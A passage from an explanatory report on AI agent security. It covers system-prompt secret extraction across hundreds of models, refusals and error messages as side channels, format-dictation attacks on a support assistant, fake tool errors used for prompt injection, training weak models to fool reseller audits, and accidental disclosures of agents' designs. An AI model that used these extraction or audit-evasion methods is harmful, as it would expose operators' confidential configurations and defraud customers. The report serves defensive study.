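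Microsoft says that padding on Azure has reduced the attack enough that it no longer considers it a practical risk. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but it is plausible even with a score of 92.9%, because small differences in score matter when the topic is rare. In the main test, GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% without padding, but its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%, so nearly all flagged conversations would have been false alarms. At 5% recall, however, the projected precision for the same model was 100%.

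There is less evidence on whether these defences hide the agent or model. Zhang and colleagues list padding-like measures but leave a full evaluation to future work. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test network defences either, but they removed groups of measurements from their classifier. Without size information, it still identified an agent team's task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with about 85% with all measurements and 10% by chance. Even perfect padding would therefore leave a usable pattern in the timing and order of events. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would hide much more, but would greatly increase bandwidth use and delay.

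Separating caches by customer is a more complete fix for leaks between customers. In Fahey's tests, cache reuse across accounts disappeared when OpenRouter's customers supplied their own provider credentials. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to lose little of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Such overlap is more common with agents, since everyone using the same coding agent sends the same thousands of tokens first.

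Sun and colleagues propose sharing the cache only for the public beginning of the prompt and separating customers after it. In their model, based on 5,713 replayed requests, this raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. The operator has to put any confidential instructions after the split. Gateways also need the provider's help, because OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, too few for a gateway with thousands of customers to give each one its own.

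*Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared cache and disguises response times only when requests look like probing. Disguising the times would not help if the interface also reported the number of cached tokens.

Separate caches do not stop a customer from learning about the model's design, because the test that revealed the design of OpenAI's embedding model also works within a single account. To prevent this, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay cached replies until they take as long as new ones. With the delay, caching would still save the provider computing time, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

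## Security tests of refusals, error messages and output formats

An agent can also reveal hidden context in the text it returns. A refusal can confirm a guess about a secret. If the order-lookup tool behind the shop's support agent fails, the raw error message may name the tool or the database it uses. If the agent replies with labelled data fields instead of prose, the reply may include fields that only the harness needs, such as a tool's arguments or the file name of an internal document.

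### A secret code in 363 models

In the Nevan study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tried to extract a secret from 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. Each model's system prompt contained the same random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to persuade each model to reveal the code. A model counted as leaking if the exact code appeared in any of its replies.

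The team got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. The remaining 50, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, never revealed the code. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5.4 leaked the code and the earlier GPT-5 did not. In a late phase, the researcher guided the agent as it tested the models that had resisted so far, and about 2,700 conversations produced one more leak.

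The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once, so a model that leaked once after many refusals counts the same as one that leaked every time. The team moved on from a model once it had leaked, so the models faced different numbers and kinds of attempts, and the results can't be used to rank models or methods of attack. The study used only one attacking agent, and the targets had no tools, retrieved documents or memory. OpenRouter's catalogue also includes many small and specialised models, such as ones tuned for role-play. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a particular company's agent would leak.

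### Refusals that confirm a guess

During the campaign, the team tested whether a model's refusals might depend on the code by sending each of three models 40 harmless requests, 20 with a fragment of the code and 20 without. None of the models refused a request without the fragment. With it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20 requests, MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as MiMo's less than once in 200 such tests.

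A refusal from MiMo is much stronger evidence about whether the fragment is present than a normal answer is. MiMo answered normally 60% of the time with the fragment and 100% of the time without it. If the fragment is initially considered equally likely to be present or absent, one normal answer lowers the probability that it is present from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or 37.5%. A refusal would make its presence almost certain, although 20 requests are too few to rule out occasional refusals without the fragment.

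The instruction never to reveal the code in any form, or to confirm or deny guesses about it, probably caused this leak. If a model follows the instruction by withholding text that matches the code, the user can see that it treats that text differently. Gemini repeated the fragment like any other text, which looks less obedient but gave the user no new information.

The researchers already knew the code, so they tested only whether refusals changed in response to it. They did not recover an unknown secret this way. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is one of the 50 models that never revealed the full code, even though the team devoted a separate phase of the campaign to it. The experiment covered only one code and three models, so it shows that the channel exists but not how common it is.

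### Refusals as a clue to the model and its rules

The wording of a refusal can also help identify the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 refusals that GPT-4o gave without explanation were identical. Llama 3.1 8B had a different stock phrase, so an observer who knew both phrases could often tell from a single refusal which of the two models wrote it. According to the same paper, newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, which makes this clue less useful for current agents.

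*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) studied how 60 models behaved in nine scenes where a user pushed them. Some habits, such as giving a warning or offering an alternative, differed by vendor across all the scenes. Habits specific to refusing differed by vendor only when the researchers pooled the scenes that called for a refusal. This suggests that an observer would need several refusals to learn much, and would then have evidence about the model's vendor rather than its exact version.

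Refusals also give hints about an operator's policies. If the shop's agent discusses delivery times but always declines to discuss a competitor's prices, its system prompt may contain a rule about competitors. But the refusal could also come from the model's training or from a separate filter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used a model to label some refusals and sometimes received a refusal from the provider's content filter instead of a label. An observer who mistook a filter's stock phrase for the model's own wording could misidentify both the model and the rule behind the refusal.

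### Error messages and requests from tools

When a tool fails, the harness usually returns the error to the model so that it can try again or explain the problem. If the harness passes on the full error text, that text enters the hidden context, and the model may repeat it to the user. *Day 17｜工具只回了一句錯誤訊息，Agent 就被騙了* (justin_log, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial, demonstrates this risk with a mock tool for looking up internal procedures. The tool's error contains a database address with an account name and password, as well as the path of an internal file. The data are invented, so the example does not show how often real agents expose such details.

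The tutorial recommends removing unnecessary details from an error before the model sees it. It also recommends keeping them out of the first log entry, because a log, screenshot or test report can preserve a secret that the model never received. Cleaning errors also helps because an attacker who controls a tool can put instructions in a fake error message. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Fake errors led the agents to carry out the attacker's instructions in 39% of attempts on average.

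The same benchmark tested tools whose schemas included an unnecessary field for the model's name. This attack succeeded in 76.5% of attempts on average, ranging from 36% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 99% with GPT-5. Models seem more willing to disclose their names in a form field, perhaps because it looks like an ordinary part of the task. The answer may still be vague. In one published example, the agent gives only "Claude", which names a family of models. Models also often get their own names wrong.

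### The support assistant that refused every direct question

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab ran on a client's customer-support assistant before its release. The testers made more than 200 attempts. In the first 129, they asked the assistant about itself in many different ways, and every attempt failed. They then dictated the format of the answer instead of asking for hidden information, and the second such request produced the first leak.

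The assistant consisted of a router that passed each request to one of several agents. Its replies exposed the router and the agents, the tools and their arguments, and the output of a classifier that screened messages for safety. They also contained retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures for support staff. An identifier in the replies showed that the developers used LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents.

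The testers did not obtain the system prompt or learn which model the client used. The fingerprinting experiments in earlier sections had the opposite result, revealing a model's name but nothing about its tools. An attacker targeting this assistant would probably have found its tools and internal procedures more useful than the model's name.

El Yadini argues that a protective rule in the system prompt "reads the question, not the answer". A question about an insurance claim is legitimate, so the rule gives the model no reason to refuse it, whatever the format of the reply. The sensitive material appears only in the answer, and nothing checked the answer before the user saw it. El Yadini does not blame LangChain and considers output filtering the only reliable fix.

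To protect the client, the article demonstrates the leak on a copy built for a fictional health insurer. The copy uses GPT-4.1 mini because the testers did not know the real model, and its server returns the model's output unchanged. El Yadini says the copy shows the mechanism but not the success rates of the original test. Testing one client's assistant cannot show how common the problem is, but the assistant was a complete system with tools and documents, which the Nevan study lacked.

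### Which parts of an agent leak most

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared parts of an agent by trying to extract private items from agents' stored memories, retrieved documents and tools. They used five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and made 30 attempts in each of five runs. The table shows the range across the models. "Everything" means all the private items the agent had selected for that request.

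| Where the private items appeared | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers or actions based on stored memories | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Arguments of tool calls | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

In the tool tests, leakage varied widely between models. DeepSeek leaked something through tool arguments in every attempt, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 27%. Retrieving more documents did not always help the attacker. When the agent retrieved four documents per request instead of the usual two, MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something in every attempt, but the share of attempts in which it leaked everything fell from 21% to 6%.

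These leaks rarely happened without an attack. When the team removed the cues for extraction from the requests but kept the tasks, the tools leaked something in at most 7% of attempts. The set-ups were small, with only five private items in the document and tool tests, so the percentages may not apply to a company's full document store. The study measured leaks of private data in general, but it is relevant to architecture because the same channels carry tool names, arguments and document metadata.

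In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) studied teams in which one agent coordinates others, using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. They counted a leak whenever an agent passed on sensitive data that the task did not require. Leaks occurred in the final reply in 27.2% of runs, in messages between agents in 68.8% and in shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of runs, sensitive data leaked inside the system but did not appear in the final reply.

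A customer of the shop would not see those internal messages, but an outside company that stores the agents' logs might, and so might an attacker who had taken over one of the agents. The test used five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may leak at different rates. But none of the agent frameworks that El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed had comparable protection for internal messages, and using a better model would not add it.

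### How testers know that a leak is real

A model can invent a convincing system prompt or list of tools, and a tester cannot tell an invention from a leak just by reading it. The tester can solve this problem by planting a random code in the real prompt or tool list and checking whether the model outputs it. There are 62^16, or about 5 × 10^28, possible codes of 16 letters and digits, so a model would essentially never produce the right one by luck.

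A tester of a real product usually does not know the right answer in advance, so a useful first check is to repeat the test. Quarkslab's testers replayed promising attempts in fresh sessions until they could reproduce the results reliably. This helps rule out one-off fabrications, but a model can give the same false answer repeatedly, as Claude Sonnet 5 did about its own name.

Confirmation from the owner is better evidence. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* lists several earlier cases, including Microsoft's confirmation in 2023 that instructions extracted from its Bing chatbot were genuine. In another case from that year, researchers attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the flaws, but not necessarily every word the researchers recovered.

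A recovered prompt may also contain details that testers can check. One research team copied the hidden instructions of Math, a popular app in OpenAI's GPT Store, and found a hidden joke feature that the developer later confirmed. Testers can check tool lists in a similar way. A model could invent the name of a refund tool, but it is unlikely to invent a result that matches the customer's order history. In a commissioned test like Quarkslab's, the client can compare the findings with the system's actual configuration.

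### From a planted code to ordinary instructions

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues conclude from each leak only that the model put a user's request above an explicit system instruction at least once. A leak does not establish how easily someone could extract a refund limit or a full set of instructions.

Ordinary instructions may be safer than the code. A model might protect something described as a password or a patient record more carefully than a meaningless code, and sixteen characters are much easier to reproduce than several thousand tokens of instructions. But operators don't usually attach such a strict warning to every sentence of a system prompt. An attacker who wants to know the refund limit also doesn't need the exact wording, and the Nevan study didn't count paraphrases or partial leaks.

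Huang and colleagues measured how much a search for exact matches can miss. They read 200 outputs from their experiments and judged that 100 revealed useful private information, 12 of which contained no exact match. If the Nevan models behaved similarly, counting only exact matches made the result somewhat too low, although a random code is harder to paraphrase than a document.

Evidence on how well system prompts resist extraction is mixed. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* reports that a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Quarkslab's target did not reveal its system prompt in more than 200 attempts, but it leaked almost everything else. A company therefore cannot infer from a well-protected system prompt that its tools and documents are equally safe.

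### What output filters can and cannot stop

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues agree with El Yadini that a company should check an agent's output with software outside the model. An attacker can phrase a request in countless ways, but the operator knows which tool names, documents and codes should not appear in a reply, so a filter can look for them whatever the user asked. This is a good reason to add a filter, but one client test is not enough to support El Yadini's claim that nothing else works.

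The filter has to cover every place where the model can write. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an assistant that could reply only with prepared messages, but whose model also filled in forms, such as the name and email address of a new user. The security company reports extracting the system prompt through these form fields, which a filter on the chat window would not have caught. A filter on the final reply would also miss the internal messages in *AgentLeak* and the arguments that an agent sends to an outside tool.

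A simple filter can also create the side channel that the Nevan team found in refusals. If it blocks every reply that contains part of a secret, a user can confirm a correct guess by seeing the reply blocked. A filter that looks only for exact text would also miss paraphrases like the 12 that Huang and colleagues found.

Stricter checks can stop an agent from completing its tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a classifier that looks for risky tool use, a different defence from an output filter but with a similar trade-off. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks that the agents completed fell from 57% to 49%. This drop occurred partly because a tool call can fail if the defence blocks an argument that the tool requires.

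A filter has less to catch if the model never receives the sensitive material. An operator can keep passwords out of the system prompt, as the security organisation OWASP advises, and strip metadata from documents and details from error messages before they reach the model. The refund limit is harder to remove because the agent may need it to answer customers. The shop can instead enforce the limit in the refund tool's code, so that a customer who learns the number still can't get a larger refund by persuading the model.

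## Audits of services that sell access to models

Some customers buy access to GPT, Claude or Gemini from resellers because the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sell such access in China. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

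The customer names a model in each request and gets text back. If a cheaper model wrote the text, the reseller keeps the difference in cost, and the customer can rarely detect the swap from a single answer. The motive may not be fraud. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider might also redirect requests because the advertised model is overloaded.

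### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer who can also get answers from the genuine model can test whether one model could have produced both sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, averages this count over many pairs of answers, and calculates a distance:

distance = (average match between two genuine answers) + (average match between two of the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

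Suppose the genuine model starts its reply to a question with "Your" 80% of the time and "The" 20% of the time, while the service's model uses each half the time. Two genuine replies start with the same word with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two replies from the service, and also 0.5 for one reply from each model. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two models were identical.

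Random variation makes the measured distance between two sets of answers differ from zero even when the models are identical. To estimate how much distance arises by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets, as AgentProv does with tool choices, and then set a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on altered versions of open models. Some were compressed by storing their weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Others had a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between some closely related Llama models, where it missed about a quarter of the swaps.

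The team then audited 31 commercial offers of four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of these answers differed more than those of a completely different model would have.

### Why an honest service can fail

Those 11 results do not prove that anyone swapped a model, because the test compares text, and the model is only one influence on the text. Another is the temperature, a number the software divides the logits by before turning them into probabilities. Halving the temperature changes the 80:20 split in the example to about 94:6, which raises the distance from zero to 0.04 even though the model is the same.

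Providers also discourage repeated words, exclude unlikely tokens, compress the model or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the equality test flagged one service's version of Mistral in every trial because the service omitted the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged that version in 21% of trials.

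A strict test can flag almost every provider. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Their method, IRIS, found differences in 14 pairs. They attribute these differences to compression and low-level software.

### Resellers that researchers had used

The best-known audit of resellers is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The team looked for resellers in the code that accompanies scientific papers, starting with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that called a language model through an online service, 21 of which used a reseller that did not document where its answers came from. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used those resellers' web addresses, added any new resellers, and repeated the search until they found no more.

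The team identified 17 resellers, used in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up the results. The team audited three resellers, called A, E and H, chosen because they were popular, publicly accessible and offered all the models of interest. Between September and December 2025, it tested eight models at each, 24 listings in total.

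LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers, matched 11 of the 24 listings (46%) to a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but less closely than the official service did.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Reseller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
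| DeepSeek-Chat | A dated release of DeepSeek-V3 | A |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |

Only four of the 11 mismatches point to a small model from another company, which is the fraud a customer would fear most. Another four point to a newer or larger model from the advertised family, a substitution that would be unlikely to save money. However, Reseller A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the mismatches within a family may also be LLMmap errors, since it tends to confuse closely related models.

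The GPT-5 result is the most striking and the hardest to believe. LLMmap matched two suspect versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official version on a difficult mathematics competition. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model should have done much worse, and suggest that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tests. A simpler explanation is that the real model was not on LLMmap's list, so LLMmap picked the nearest one that was. Both matches were looser than any match LLMmap made for an official service. The suspect versions probably did differ from the official one, but they may not have been running GLM-4-9B.

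The equality test's findings were similar overall. By a count of the published results, it found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons with the official services: 19 of 22 for A, 14 of 22 for H and 7 of 22 for E.

LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% at the official service. The team suspects that the resellers used the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short. A listing's price did not predict how much accuracy it lost.

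### Checking the audit against known models

To find out how often their methods were wrong, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built six services. Three served the advertised model. The other three made substitutions like those in the audit: GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-Chat in place of DeepSeek-Reasoner. The team sent each service 100 queries for LLMmap and issued another 600 requests for the equality test.

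| Method | Honest service flagged | Swap missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Equality test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

With a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest listings would produce less than one mismatch on average, so chance does not explain the 11 mismatches. But the check that measured this rate was easier than the audit, because LLMmap had a reference for every model involved and the published set-up includes no honest service with an added system prompt or unusual sampling settings. The error rates therefore apply to choosing among known models under ordinary conditions.

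The 46% describes 24 listings at three popular resellers, and the team does not extend it to the other 14. It should not be read as the share of dishonest resellers in the whole market.

### One answer per question

A seller can easily recognise an equality test that asks the same question ten times, and could send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. In the uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues, the auditor avoids this repetition by sending the service 100 ordinary user questions, once each. The auditor also generates 100 answers to each question with a genuine copy of the model.

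The auditor then scores each answer by how far down its words appear in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens, and ranks the service's answer among the 100 genuine ones. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For example, out of 100 answers from the service, about ten should land in the top tenth. If 30 do, the service is probably running something else.

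Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 86% to 90% when the substitute was the same model with a hidden system prompt that removed its safety rules. It was 39% to 64% for models compressed to 4 bits per weight and 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, so a seller could probably use an 8-bit version without being noticed.

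The test also needs the model's weights, so it can check a company that hosts Llama but not a reseller of Claude or GPT-5. To check a closed model, the customer has to collect reference answers from the official service, which KBF and the equality test allow.

### Sellers that swap only some answers

A service that cheats carefully would use the wrong model for only a fraction of its answers. The equality test is bad at detecting this, because the distance it measures shrinks with the square of that fraction. In the earlier example, a service that used the wrong model for a tenth of its replies would start 77% of all its replies with "Your", and the distance would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test flagged the service about as rarely as it would flag an honest one.

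Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address partial substitution and honest variation together. Unusual settings make all of a service's answers slightly more or less predictable, while occasional substitution leaves most answers alone and makes a few very odd. API-TAIL has three steps:

1. It runs the genuine model on each answer and measures how surprising the text is. The score is the total surprise minus the surprise the model would expect, divided by the standard deviation. An answer with a surprise of 60, where the model expects 40 with a standard deviation of 5, scores 4.
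2. It finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average out to about zero. This removes most of the effect of the service's settings.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and allows for the one that produces the most odd answers.

In the team's tests, the limit was between five and eight odd answers out of 200. The team audited 26 ordinary services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed genuine answers with answers from six other models. With 200 requests and 10% of answers substituted, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 99%.

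The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. One provider's version was detectable 33% of the time from short answers and 69% of the time from long ones. With 400 requests, those rates rose to 62% and 93%. With long answers and default settings, API-TAIL detected the developer's own version at most 7% of the time, even when that version supplied a quarter of the answers.

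API-TAIL's results depend heavily on which configurations are treated as plausible. When the team left out settings that penalise repetition, API-TAIL flagged the service run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits with short answers. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged a service that differs from the plain model but openly documents adding its own system prompt.

| Test | Reference needed | Requests | Honest services flagged | Changes detected |
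| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality test | Genuine answers | 250 | 5% by design | Median of 77% for compressed or watermarked models |
| Uniformity test | Model weights | 100 | 5% by design | 39–64% for 4-bit models, averaged over all shares of substituted answers |
| IRIS | Genuine answers | Set by a pilot test | 1.7% | 85% on average with 30% of answers substituted |
| API-TAIL | Model weights | 200 | At most 6.9% | Median of 99% with 10% of answers substituted |

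The teams set themselves different tasks, so the rows do not rank the methods. The IRIS figures cover only pairs of models that the pilot had shown to be distinguishable. Mei and colleagues compared API-TAIL directly with the equality and uniformity tests, adjusting all three to tolerate the same honest settings. The equality and uniformity tests then detected none of the 10% substitutions. This comparison comes from API-TAIL's own developers, who had to adapt both older tests, but it shows how much power a test can lose when it has to tolerate honest variation.

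### Training a weak model to pass

All these audits assume that the substitute model has not been altered to fool them. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied a seller who trains a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. They assumed that the seller knows the audit method and the kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. Each cell of the table gives figures for the untrained weak model, the trained imitator and the genuine strong model, in that order.

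| Weak model posing as strong model | Passes LLMmap | Passes equality test | Solves school maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.1, 2B as 7B | 12%, 95%, 92% | 7%, 23%, 100% | 11%, 9%, 50% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 4%, 76%, 81% | 33%, 40%, 97% | 55%, 56%, 73% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B as 14B | 6%, 80%, 91% | 43%, 60%, 97% | 80%, 78%, 86% |

The imitators passed LLMmap about as often as the genuine models did, but became no better at mathematics. They did worse on the equality test, which is based on whole answers to general questions. Imitating another company's model was also harder. The two imitators of this kind passed LLMmap 0% and 6% of the time, although they fooled a writing-style classifier in more than 95% of attempts.

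The experiment used small models that were about two years old, and nobody has shown that a seller could do the same with a current flagship. The result still weakens any audit that relies on one published method. Customers can also test what they are paying for by giving the service difficult tasks from their own work. Public benchmarks are less suitable because a seller can recognise the questions and send them to the genuine model.

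### What stronger proof would add

A failed audit shows that a service's answers differ from the reference. If they also match another specific model, the customer has evidence of a swap, but not proof of which model ran or who swapped it. The reseller's own supplier may have misled it. A passed audit is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the sampled requests and the seller can change models the next day. The same limits apply to LIDAR's audits of coding agents.

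Hardware can provide a different kind of evidence about which model a service runs. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and the customer can compare this with a hash published by the model's developer. The customer's connection must also end inside the sealed area, or a middleman could show a valid statement and answer with another model.

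Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and delayed the first token by 11 milliseconds. A customer who relies on the sealed area has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need by letting a provider prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a given model produced an answer, but such proofs still require far too much computation for large models.

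Both methods would establish which weights ran, which questioning the model cannot do. They would reveal an added system prompt only if the proof also covered the software that assembles the model's input. They also need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A reseller of Claude has no weights to put in a sealed processor, so the proof would have to come from Anthropic or a cloud company that hosts Claude for Anthropic.

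### The customer's side of the leak

Until sellers offer proof of which model they are running, customers have to identify it from the same signals that attackers use. Token probabilities are the clearest example. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software, because an auditor with a genuine copy of the model can use them to detect even compression or a minor version change. When providers restricted access to these probabilities after the 2024 work on model stealing, customers also lost a good test.

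A provider that made its model's wording indistinguishable from a competitor's would make it harder for attackers to identify the model, but also harder for auditors to detect a reseller's false label. A signed hardware statement sent only to the paying customer could ease this conflict by proving the model's identity to that customer without revealing it to everyone who talks to the agent.

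## Disclosures in shipped products and scans by attackers

On 19 March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a model for its coding agent, without saying that it had started from another company's model. Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn found an internal identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the app's traffic. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Without needing reference answers or statistics, Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 with further training.

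### Composer 2 and its base model

Accounts of the discovery differ. VentureBeat's, the most detailed, says that Fynn read the identifier in a request leaving the app. Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash After Revealing Its Coding Model Was Built On Moonshot* says it appeared in the system's responses, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery. Whether it was in a request or a response, the identifier contained the model's name, so this was direct disclosure rather than a side channel.

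According to Fynn, Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and probably overlooked it for Composer 2. Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, but Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the base model within hours. By 21 March, co-founder Aman Sanger had called the failure to disclose it "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model.

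According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. The rest went into Cursor's own training, which the company described later that month in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing base models on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state and predicting Cursor's own code, and after considering how efficiently each model would run. It trained Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions that used the same harness as the product.

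The technical report also lists the agent's main tools and the parts of its prompt, so Cursor voluntarily published much more about the agent than the identifier had revealed. The company seems to have been more sensitive about where the model came from than about how the agent works. VentureBeat and The Decoder both suspect a commercial motive, since Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion depends partly on its reputation as a company that can build its own models.

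The disclosure also raised the question of whether Cursor had complied with Kimi K2.5's licence. The licence permits commercial use, and Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirements at first, but Moonshot's public response was supportive. Rush has since named Kimi K2.5 and thanked its makers in *A technical report on Composer 2*, and Cursor names the same base for Composer 2.5.

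None of these accounts reports an attack that used the disclosure. An attacker could download Kimi K2.5 and test attacks on it, but Cursor's additional training changed the model's behaviour, so an attack that worked on Kimi K2.5 might fail on Composer 2. At launch, Composer 2 was available only inside Cursor's products, so a closed-set fingerprinting test could at best have matched it to a related model such as Kimi K2.5.

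### Manus and Claude Code

The Chinese startup Monica launched its Manus agent as an invitation-only preview in March 2025 and said only that several models powered it. A user then asked the agent for the code in its sandbox, the isolated computer where it runs tasks. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), the code indicated that Manus used Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and the open-source browser harness Browser Use. This too was direct disclosure, because the agent provided the files itself.

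Manus's chief researcher, Yichao Ji, confirmed the basic design and specified that the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. He said that people who tried to extract the system's prompts usually got invented text, because users talk only to an agent that executes tasks and has no access to what the planning and knowledge agents know. The company had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because a model can't repeat text it never received. The only consequence The Decoder documents is Ji's fuller account of the system.

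In 2026, Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source code through a packaging mistake rather than anything the agent did. On 31 March, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026). The code was about 512,000 lines long (TechSpot, 2026) and covered the agent's architecture, tool integrations and execution logic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic blamed human error and said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company had accidentally revealed an upcoming model days earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026).

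Anthropic withdrew the package, but developers had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The personal website pete-builds (2026) records more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests and a letter from a US congressman about national security. Some developers translated the code into other programming languages to avoid the takedowns.

The site also records two security developments by 3 April. Criminals spread malware by exploiting people's curiosity about the leak rather than any knowledge of Claude Code's design. Separately, the security company Adversa AI found a flaw that let some commands bypass Claude Code's safety checks. Of everything reported after the three disclosures, this comes closest to an attack made easier by knowing an agent's design, but it was a researcher's finding rather than a reported attack. The timing suggests that the exposed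 code may have helped Adversa AI find the flaw, though researchers also find flaws without seeing source code.

### GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions

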